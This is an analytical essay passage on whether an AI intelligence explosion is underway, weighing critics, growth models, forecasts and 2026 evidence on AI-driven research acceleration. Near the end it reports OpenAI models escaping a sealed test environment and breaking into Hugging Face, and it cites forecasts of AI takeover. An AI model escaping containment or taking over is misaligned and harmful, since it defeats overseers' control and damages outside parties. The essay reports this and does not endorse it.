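With s = 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before, and the formula goes to infinity at year 5. This is hyperbolic growth again, with AI research in place of the pairs of people in a network. With s = −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The middle column follows from Chalmers's proportionality thesis if each generation takes the same amount of time.

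In the right-hand column, progress slows the whole time, but AI still becomes 32 times better in five years and 243 times better in ten, which would change a great deal. Somebody can therefore deny that an explosion is coming and still expect an extraordinary couple of decades.

### Ideas get harder to find

Probably the most important objection came from Robin Hanson in his 1998 symposium. He thought people were imagining an engineer who makes himself 1% smarter, uses the extra intelligence to do it again a little faster, and so on forever. This works only if the task stays equally hard, but people usually make the easiest improvements first. Teachers start with the most valuable concepts, and the benefit of more schooling eventually falls off. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Average IQ scores rose at a steady pace for most of the twentieth century. Computers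 had been making engineers more capable for decades, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, hadn't sped up.

Hanson was right that β is greater than zero, but he would need it to be greater than λ, which doesn't follow. His chip design example also has a gap, because the computers did only part of the engineers' work and nobody was speeding up the people who did the rest.

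The philosopher David Thorstad supports the objection with figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish bite first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the amount of research needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing the researchers with machines won't remove it.

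His chip figures, however, support the other side fairly well. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, while an eighteenfold rise in research effort is only a little over four. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings in the number of transistors. Ideas were getting harder to find, but far too slowly to cancel the benefit of more research. If twice as many transistors meant twice as much chip research, these returns would be more than enough for runaway growth.

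Thorstad also objects that doubling the number of transistors presumably yields much less than double the intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear improvement.

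But whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. On the usual chess rating scale, every 400 points multiply a player's odds by ten, so when the rating rises linearly, the odds rise exponentially. Chalmers had already noticed that any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be rescaled, for example by taking logarithms, so that the argument fails. The scale that matters for an explosion is how much AI research a system can do, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure.

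Thorstad has a stronger objection to Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He said that a relatively small difference in design ability seems to have determined whether the result was a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy gains. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. One early case can't support a claim about a hundred generations of machines, so Chalmers left his most important assumption nearly undefended.

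Thorstad concludes that the singularity is an extraordinary claim and should need extraordinary evidence. This is fair to the most dramatic versions, such as a model of Bostrom's he discusses in which intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. It is less fair to the claim that s is slightly above zero, because nobody has a good reason to treat an s of −0.1 as ordinary and 0.1 as extraordinary.

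### The slow outside world

Max More, a philosopher who contributed to the same 1998 symposium, had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he expected it to lead to "a Surge, not a Singularity". A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything physical, it would need money, factories and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their usual speed. Businesses had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became apparent, because they first had to reorganize around the new machines.

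More's point applies especially to processes that mix fast and slow steps. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent waiting for something nobody can speed up, the project can never go more than ten times faster, even if everything else takes no time. Thorstad uses the same arithmetic to argue against runaway growth in self-improving software, where the slowest component sets the limit.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tested a modern form of the objection with a simulation. Simulated researchers test a list of hypotheses, most of them useless, one at a time. More intelligent researchers are better at choosing which hypothesis to test, but each test takes them just as long. When tests were slow, as in physical experiments, even a researcher who always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to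 finish. When tests were a hundred times faster, as in purely digital work, the same researcher needed 9.4.

Some of this result follows from how Luuk set up the simulation. In his model intelligence can't shorten a test, though a clever scientist might think of a quicker test or a way to learn more from each one. He also proves that intelligence can speed up research by no more than the ratio of the smarter researcher's intelligence to the less smart one's. This limit depends on the ratio one assumes, which was 9 in his main comparison and 1,000 in another.

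His exception for digital work is more important. AI research depends unusually little on slow physical processes, because its experiments and products are both programs. Researchers can test a new training method without waiting for a crop to grow or a patient to recover. So More could be right about medicine and manufacturing even if an intelligence explosion were happening inside a few data centres. For a while, the world would contain extremely capable machines but look much as it did before. Chalmers's conclusion would then be true, but a singularity in Vinge's sense wouldn't happen until factories caught up.

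### Can machines do the research without people?

The model assumes that AI does all the research, and several critics doubt that it ever will.

Charles Stross, who wrote *Accelerando*, argued in a 2011 essay that nobody wants human-equivalent AI. He thought people want machines that understand instructions and do useful work, not a self-driving car with its own opinion about where to go. A conscious machine would also raise awkward questions about whether its owner may switch it off. Stross admitted that he couldn't prove there would be no singularity.

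Chalmers would call this a motivational defeater, the kind of obstacle he thought most likely to prevent an explosion. The objection works well against machines with wishes of their own. But a program needs no wishes to design a better program when somebody tells it to, and an obedient AI researcher is the kind of tool that Stross says people want. A government might still ban such research out of fear, but when Chalmers asked staff and cadets at the US military academy at West Point, they thought theirs wouldn't, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power succeeded first.

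In a 2021 essay for *The New Yorker*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang objected to the idea that a program could keep improving itself. His best example is a compiler, the program that translates what programmers write into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler can produce a faster version of itself by translating its own code, but if the faster version repeats the process, it produces an identical copy, so the improvement stops after one round. Chiang thought that real improvement happens in whole civilizations, where many people build on one another's inventions over a long time, and that a single very clever mind can't replace this process.

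The compiler stops because it applies a fixed set of tricks and can't invent new ones. Good's machine can, by definition, so the example shows only that some self-improving programs stop finding improvements, which is the problem of β again. Chiang's remark about civilizations is more interesting. I find it persuasive about a single machine, but a company with a capable AI researcher could run a hundred thousand copies that read each other's results, and together they would resemble a civilization more than a lone genius.

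In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) makes a similar complaint about existing systems. He grants that AI can improve parts of the machinery it runs on. AlphaEvolve, for example, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model inside it. But people set the goal and decide what to do with the result. He compares this to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of a cell's components but have not gotten them to sustain one another, and where reactions that work separately can fail when combined.

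Klainerman is right that improving a component under human direction is different from a process that keeps itself going. He treats the difference as all or nothing, however, when it could equally be a matter of degree. A cell that is 90% assembled is dead, but AI that does 90% of the research still saves people most of the work. He also asks the hard question of what numerical score a machine could have optimized to discover calculus or general relativity. Runaway growth may not depend on answering it, because much of the progress in AI has come from many small improvements to familiar methods, each of which researchers could test with a score.

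### Would cheaper computing speed up the economy?

Even if computing keeps getting cheaper, the economy may not grow any faster, as the economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005). He was responding to Kurzweil's book, most of which he thought was nonsense, but he took the appeal to Moore's law seriously and asked what people do when computing gets much cheaper.

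The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a price. If it is exactly 1, halving the price doubles the amount people buy, so they spend the same as before. If it is more than 1 they spend more in total, and if it is less than 1 they spend less. Small differences add up. Suppose that computing starts at 3% of the economy, that spending on everything else stays the same, and that the price of computing halves ten times:

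| Elasticity | Change in spending on computing | Share of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | about 50% |
| 1 | none | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1/32 as much | about 0.1% |

In the top row, computing takes over more and more of the economy, and the rest starts to grow at the pace of computing. In the bottom row, computing becomes almost free and hardly matters to growth, just as nobody today gets rich from doing the calculations that once employed rooms full of clerks. Only an elasticity very close to 1 gives the steady growth of recent decades, which is why Quiggin called it a knife-edge. In 2005 he guessed that the elasticity was a bit above 1. He didn't know how likely the explosive case was, but pointed out that even a small chance of it would greatly raise the average forecast.

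Quiggin reposted his full review of Kurzweil in *Singularity review repost* (2012), saying he saw little need to change it. He published it again in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, remarking that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is always twenty years away. That November he reissued it under the original title and applied the question to the AI companies. The price of using a language model was falling fast and demand was growing fast, but it was unclear whether demand would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He thought it a little more plausible that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others unchanged, in which case investors would lose most of their money.

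Quiggin's knife-edge argument describes the economic consequences of an explosion better than its causes, so it doesn't directly bear on whether AI can improve AI. It matters to that loop mainly because companies will buy fewer chips if revenue disappoints, and researchers will have to make do with the ones they have. The elasticity can also change. People want only so many spreadsheets, but if a computer could do any job that a person does, the demand for computing would include the demand for workers, which is most of what businesses pay for. Quiggin accepts this, since he agrees that superintelligent agents would take over the economy if they became a reality.

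### Measuring the returns

In 2025 the research group Forethought tried to estimate whether software research alone could set off runaway growth if AI did all the work and the number of chips stayed fixed. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast algorithms had become more efficient with how fast the research effort behind them had grown. They called the result r, the number of times software improves twofold when total research to date doubles. In the growth model, r is λ divided by β, so r is above 1 exactly when s is above zero.

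A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for r, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6 that covers nearly the whole dispute. If λ is 0.6, the central estimate makes s equal to 0.1, and the formula diverges at year 10. At the top of the range, it diverges a little after year 2. At the bottom, s is −0.9, and AI becomes only about 13 times better in a decade. Davidson and Houlden didn't expect AI to improve infinitely, because they also allowed for limits on how efficient software can get. They guessed that an explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

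These estimates have a weakness that is hard to fix. The number of researchers and the computing power they used for experiments grew at the same time, and the historical data don't show how much of the progress came from each. If most of it came from computing power, many AI researchers with no extra chips would achieve much less than the estimates suggest.

Also in 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked how easily an AI company can replace experiments with thinking. If this is easy, more and better AI researchers can keep speeding up progress on a fixed number of chips. Otherwise, the number of chips eventually limits progress, because the researchers have to wait to use them. Whitfill and Wu analysed data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 in two ways and got opposite answers.

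The baseline version counts all the computing power a company has for research. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, companies bought vastly more of it for each researcher. Buyers do this when one thing can easily replace another, so computing and researchers look like good substitutes.

The other version counts only experiments near the size of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became far more expensive, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. Yet companies didn't give up such experiments and hire more people instead. This suggests that they need both computing and people, and that neither can replace the other, so chips look like a severe bottleneck.

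Both versions use the same companies and the same years. Their results differ because they count different things as an experiment. Which count is right depends on whether small tests reliably predict what will work in a large model. If they do, a clever researcher with limited chips can learn a great deal from them, but if many improvements appear only at full size, researchers have to run expensive experiments at that size. AI researchers presumably have some idea of which is closer to the truth, but data from four companies can't settle it.

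All of these calculations assume that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, better AI adds less to the total research effort. As a rough extension of the model, suppose that AI's share of the work is a, and that people and machines can partly replace one another. Then s becomes λa − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, s is −0.2 when AI does half the research, zero when it does five sixths, and 0.1 when it does everything. So even without a breakthrough, the loop could go from fading to sustaining itself as AI takes over a few more tasks.

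In a September 2026 assessment that fits this picture, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops weren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves but were getting stronger. In the model's terms, s would be negative and rising. It may not get above zero, because β may also rise as the easier ideas run out, and the last sixth of the work may well be the hardest to automate.

### The premise that carries the dispute

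Critics still attack all three of Chalmers's premises, but the first two matter less to the dispute than they used to. Hanson and More accepted in 1998 that machines would match people. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he still thinks the singularity hypothesis is false. Even Klainerman, who doesn't expect machines to invent new theories any time soon, expects them to keep overtaking people at tasks we once treated as tests of intelligence.

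The dispute is mostly about the third premise, especially the proportionality thesis. In the growth model, the question is whether s is above zero once AI does the research, and how long it stays there. Chalmers supported the thesis with one example, which Thorstad has shown is weak. But the critics have mainly shown that ideas get harder to find, which is already an assumption of Forethought's model. Neither side has shown which effect is larger. The best estimates of s fall on both sides of zero, as do the two answers about chips.

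It would help to know whether software improves faster or slower as AI does more of the research on a fixed supply of chips, but this is hard to see early on. After one year, the explosive version in the table is at 3.1 and the fading version is at 2.5, and nobody can yet measure AI's research ability accurately enough to tell the two apart with much confidence.

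## How have the dated predictions fared, and has the singularity begun?

Several people who expected runaway growth also said when it would come, and some of their dates have passed or soon will.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | When | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | Somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine | more probably than not by the end of 2000 | missed |
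| Vinge (1993) | Somebody creates greater-than-human intelligence | between 2005 and 2030 | open |
| Kurzweil (2005) | AI matches human intelligence | by 2029 | open |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Machine intelligence far exceeds all human intelligence | by 2045 | open |

Nobody built Good's machine by his deadline, but he had only called it more probable than not, and one miss can't refute a forecast like that. Such forecasts are commonly scored by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Good meant 60%, he scores 0.36, while a sceptic who gave the machine a 10% chance scores 0.01 and someone who was certain of it scores 1.

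Vinge's paper has a second deadline, which people often overlook. He wrote in the abstract that we would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* uses this deadline and puts us only a few years past it. But the forecast is hard to prove wrong, because if somebody builds a superintelligence in 2029 with methods known in 2023, a defender can say that the means existed in time. The 2030 date is a fairer test, and it is about four years away.

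Kurzweil gave an unusually precise test for his 2029 prediction. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029. The test is far harder than fooling a stranger for five minutes, because three judges each hold two-hour online interviews with the computer and with three people. To pass, the computer has to convince at least two judges that it's human and seem at least as human as two of the three people.

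His 2045 forecast is much vaguer. He expected the machine intelligence created in that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Nobody knows how to measure this, so people could still disagree after 2045 about whether he was right. He derives the date from what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns. Like Broderick, he describes progress as a series of S-shaped curves, though Fisher and Severini note that he expects each one to be steeper than the last. He repeated both dates in 2024.

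### Kurzweil's record

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later graded 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86% entirely or essentially correct.

Other people were less impressed. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the 2009 list into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them. In the results he published in 2013, 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and 46% were false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers was harsher, at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil's big misses included the prediction that people would create most text by talking to their computers.

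Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers rating 105 predictions. This time more than half of their ratings were an outright "false". He had recruited the volunteers mainly through LessWrong, a forum whose readers take the singularity seriously, so hostility to the idea probably doesn't explain the result.

Getting four in ten right isn't bad for specific claims about technology ten years ahead, and most people would do worse. But Kurzweil's accuracy fell sharply at twenty years, and his 2005 prediction of a singularity in 2045 looked forty years ahead. His record is also mostly about gadgets and how people use them. It is some evidence that he expects things too early, but little evidence about whether machines will outthink us.

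### Always twenty years away

Quiggin's joke that superhuman AI is always twenty years away is roughly true of the forecasts. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's, and dates that had already failed were much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala also found little evidence for the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives.

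In 1988, for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected human-level AI by 2010. Ten years later he moved the date to 2040.

This means an expert's date, on its own, has been worth very little. A new date could still be right. If forecasters always say twenty years, they will eventually be right, but nobody can tell in advance when.

Predicted dates also depend a lot on how the question is worded. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. For machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

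### The forecasts of November 2026

Some prominent forecasters now give timelines shorter than twenty years. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, brought its timeline forward by five months in November. It now expects a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 and gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Its co-founder Eli Lifland wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

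The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is a little more cautious. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it's only a possibility. Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, said on a podcast that AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

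Much of the recent movement in these forecasts came from a single report on the AI company Anthropic, which all the forecasters had read. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had relied on separate sources. If that report is misleading, they could all be wrong.

They do deserve credit for choosing dates near enough that we will soon know if they were wrong. Someone who predicts 2045 puts their reputation at less risk, because no one can check the prediction for many years.

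### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Meanwhile, some of the people who run AI companies have stopped forecasting the singularity and started announcing it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have both moved steadily closer:

| Date | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman | "near the singularity; unclear which side" |
| February 2025 | Musk | "We are on the event horizon of the singularity" |
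| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" |
| January 2026 | Musk | "we have entered the singularity" |
| July 2026 | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |

The event horizon of a black hole is the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Klainerman, who quotes both men's 2025 remarks, takes the metaphor to mean that AI can now improve itself without people, and doubts that this has happened. The metaphor is awkward for an announcement, because someone who falls into a large enough black hole notices nothing special at the horizon. If we had passed one, we couldn't tell by looking around.

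Altman's June 2025 line opens his essay "The Gentle Singularity", which is much milder than its opening. Fortune (2025) quotes him as writing that people were close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He conceded that AI wasn't yet rewriting its own code autonomously, and called what existed "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also forecast that systems able to work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027. The 2026 forecast looks pretty good after this year's results in mathematics.

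Altman made the July 2026 remark on the podcast *Relentless*. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) dates it to 25 July. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Musk was replying to a post about recent advances, including the same incident. Altman also described the change as part of "one crazy exponential" with no decisive tipping point, so by his own account nothing marks July 2026 as the moment the singularity began.

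Journalists couldn't agree on what he had claimed:

- Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, explained the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself.
- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, explained it as AI that surpasses humans.
- Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, explained it as AI driving change faster than people can keep up.

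These are three different claims, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

Others have made similar claims. In August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st", though they admitted that the term was fuzzy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that "the singularity is here". When he published the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote more cautiously of its "early stages".

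Anyone's sense that the singularity is happening now is also hard to trust. Kevin Kelly, who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, pointed out in 2006 that Kurzweil's chart of milestones measures time backwards from the present, so it would have shown a singularity arriving "now" in almost any year someone drew it.

### How fast is it going?

The Collisons had data to support their claim. According to Kahn, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's service for founders more than doubled, new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, and the median new business in 2026 was earning 50% more than the 2025 group had at the same stage. Census data also show 20% more one-person firms since 2025, while the number of larger new firms has stayed roughly flat, which fits the idea that founders are using AI instead of hiring employees.

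AI may well have caused this boom, but a 50% rise in Stripe sign-ups is not what Vinge meant by the singularity. FT Alphaville's *the silicon god delusion* rightly objects that the letter discusses the singularity only in terms of company formation, and asks whether we are supposed to think of corporations as superintelligent beings that improve themselves.

Clark's numbers are modest too. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) describes an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which American output grows from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or about 9% a year. That would be astonishing for a rich country, but China grew at about that rate for three decades without its future becoming unknowable.

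Measures of AI itself show faster progress. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one Capabilities Index, and the best score on it has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The rate has been fairly steady since that increase, whereas runaway progress would require it to keep rising.

METR's time horizon is the other popular measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On the original tasks, this length was doubling about every four months. In May, however, METR warned that readings above 16 hours, a level the best models had already reached, were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results from a new set with much longer tasks.

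The exponential trend continued on tasks that a computer can check. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models did much worse on tasks that needed judgement. For instance, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Companies train models largely by rewarding them for answers that a computer can check, so it's not surprising that models improve fastest on tasks with such answers, which don't include choosing what to research next.

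Ramez Naam, who debated Dvorsky in 2014, develops this into a full argument against the short timelines in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares the charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that real work is messier than benchmarks. He also finds that from June to October, the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's agents could do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

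The gap he describes is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On METR's old benchmark, the best models succeeded about half the time at tasks that would take a person 16 hours or more.

Naam is less convincing about the trend. In March the figure for those tasks was only 23%. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. AI performance on real work may be years behind the benchmarks and still be improving very quickly, and a few months of data can't show whether the gap will keep growing.

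### Is AI improving AI?

In September, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it hadn't yet seen a sustained doubling of its pace. The increase would look alarming if the explosion depended only on how much of the research AI does.

Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The METR team had spent 11 weeks looking at the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

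Much of the difference from earlier estimates comes from models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi says one could still argue from the public models alone that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks that argument fails once the internal models are included.

METR was confident that the company hadn't sped up simply by increasing its training compute faster. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also lists some serious weaknesses, including that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies.

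Readers also can't check the most important evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of it. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap for going faster. That's a sensible reason, but it leaves everyone else relying on METR's judgement.

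Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because employees had put little effort into their answers, and because a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the whole company.

The two figures needn't conflict. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and doesn't change the rest. The whole job then takes about 5% plus 45% of the old time, or about half, so the company works about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would work only about 2.2 times as fast. Max More's point about slow steps applies here, and further gains depend mainly on how quickly the other 45% shrinks.

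The doubling also doesn't settle whether growth will run away. In the growth model, with λ at 0.6, doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as much research effort. AI could have supplied that extra effort by taking over work people used to do, but it can take over each piece of work only once. A year like Anthropic's last one could therefore come before either runaway growth or a slowdown. It is also consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' view that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining.

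METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but said it wasn't confident because it had changed its mind several times during the assessment. It also found that AI was mostly helping researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI's results are similarly mixed, with its agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involve launching one and 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves models to users.

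If "singularity" means that AI has begun to speed up AI research, there is decent evidence that it has started, at least at one company, but the intelligence explosion that Good described has not.

### Has anything surpassed us?

Vinge's singularity requires an intelligence greater than ours, and the strongest evidence that one exists comes from mathematics. In October, OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, that address more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the papers.

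That is a real example of people failing to keep up, but a limited one, because people can check a proof. Klainerman accepts that many of the results are correct but argues that mathematics is more than proving theorems. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries of the solutions, and it was his theory that changed mathematics. Klainerman thinks machines have shown that they can do work like Abel's, but not like Galois's.

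Even if he's wrong, a system that is superhuman at mathematics but can't design a useful test of AI isn't yet well beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. Greater-than-human intelligence now exists in some fields, but Vinge presumably had more of them in mind.

The break-in at Hugging Face is weaker evidence. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity, an AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself as well as escape control. These models were still trying to finish a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The break-in does show that a machine can do serious harm well short of a singularity.

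Kurzweil's version of the singularity requires people to merge with their machines, which nobody has done. Kahn notes that Musk and Altman have talked about people eventually needing to do so.

### Has the future become harder to predict?

If we had reached a prediction horizon, forecasters should be doing worse than they used to. Some of their forecasts have been badly wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, gave it 2.3% on average, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

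METR's result also surprised people. Thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, though he may have been right, since METR's range starts at 1.1.

*AI 2027* missed in the opposite direction, expecting faster progress in 2025 than occurred, though thezvi now thinks that events are several months ahead of its schedule. If the singularity is a point beyond which the future can't be predicted, errors of a few months either way are little evidence that it has begun. Today's forecasters would have to make very large errors to do worse than Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, who were all too early by years or decades.

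Most of the remaining uncertainty arises because small differences in acceleration add up quickly. If Anthropic keeps its doubled pace, then by October 2030, two months before Vinge's predicted range ends, it will have made as much progress as it would have in eight years at the old rate. If the pace doubles again each year, it will have made thirty years' worth.
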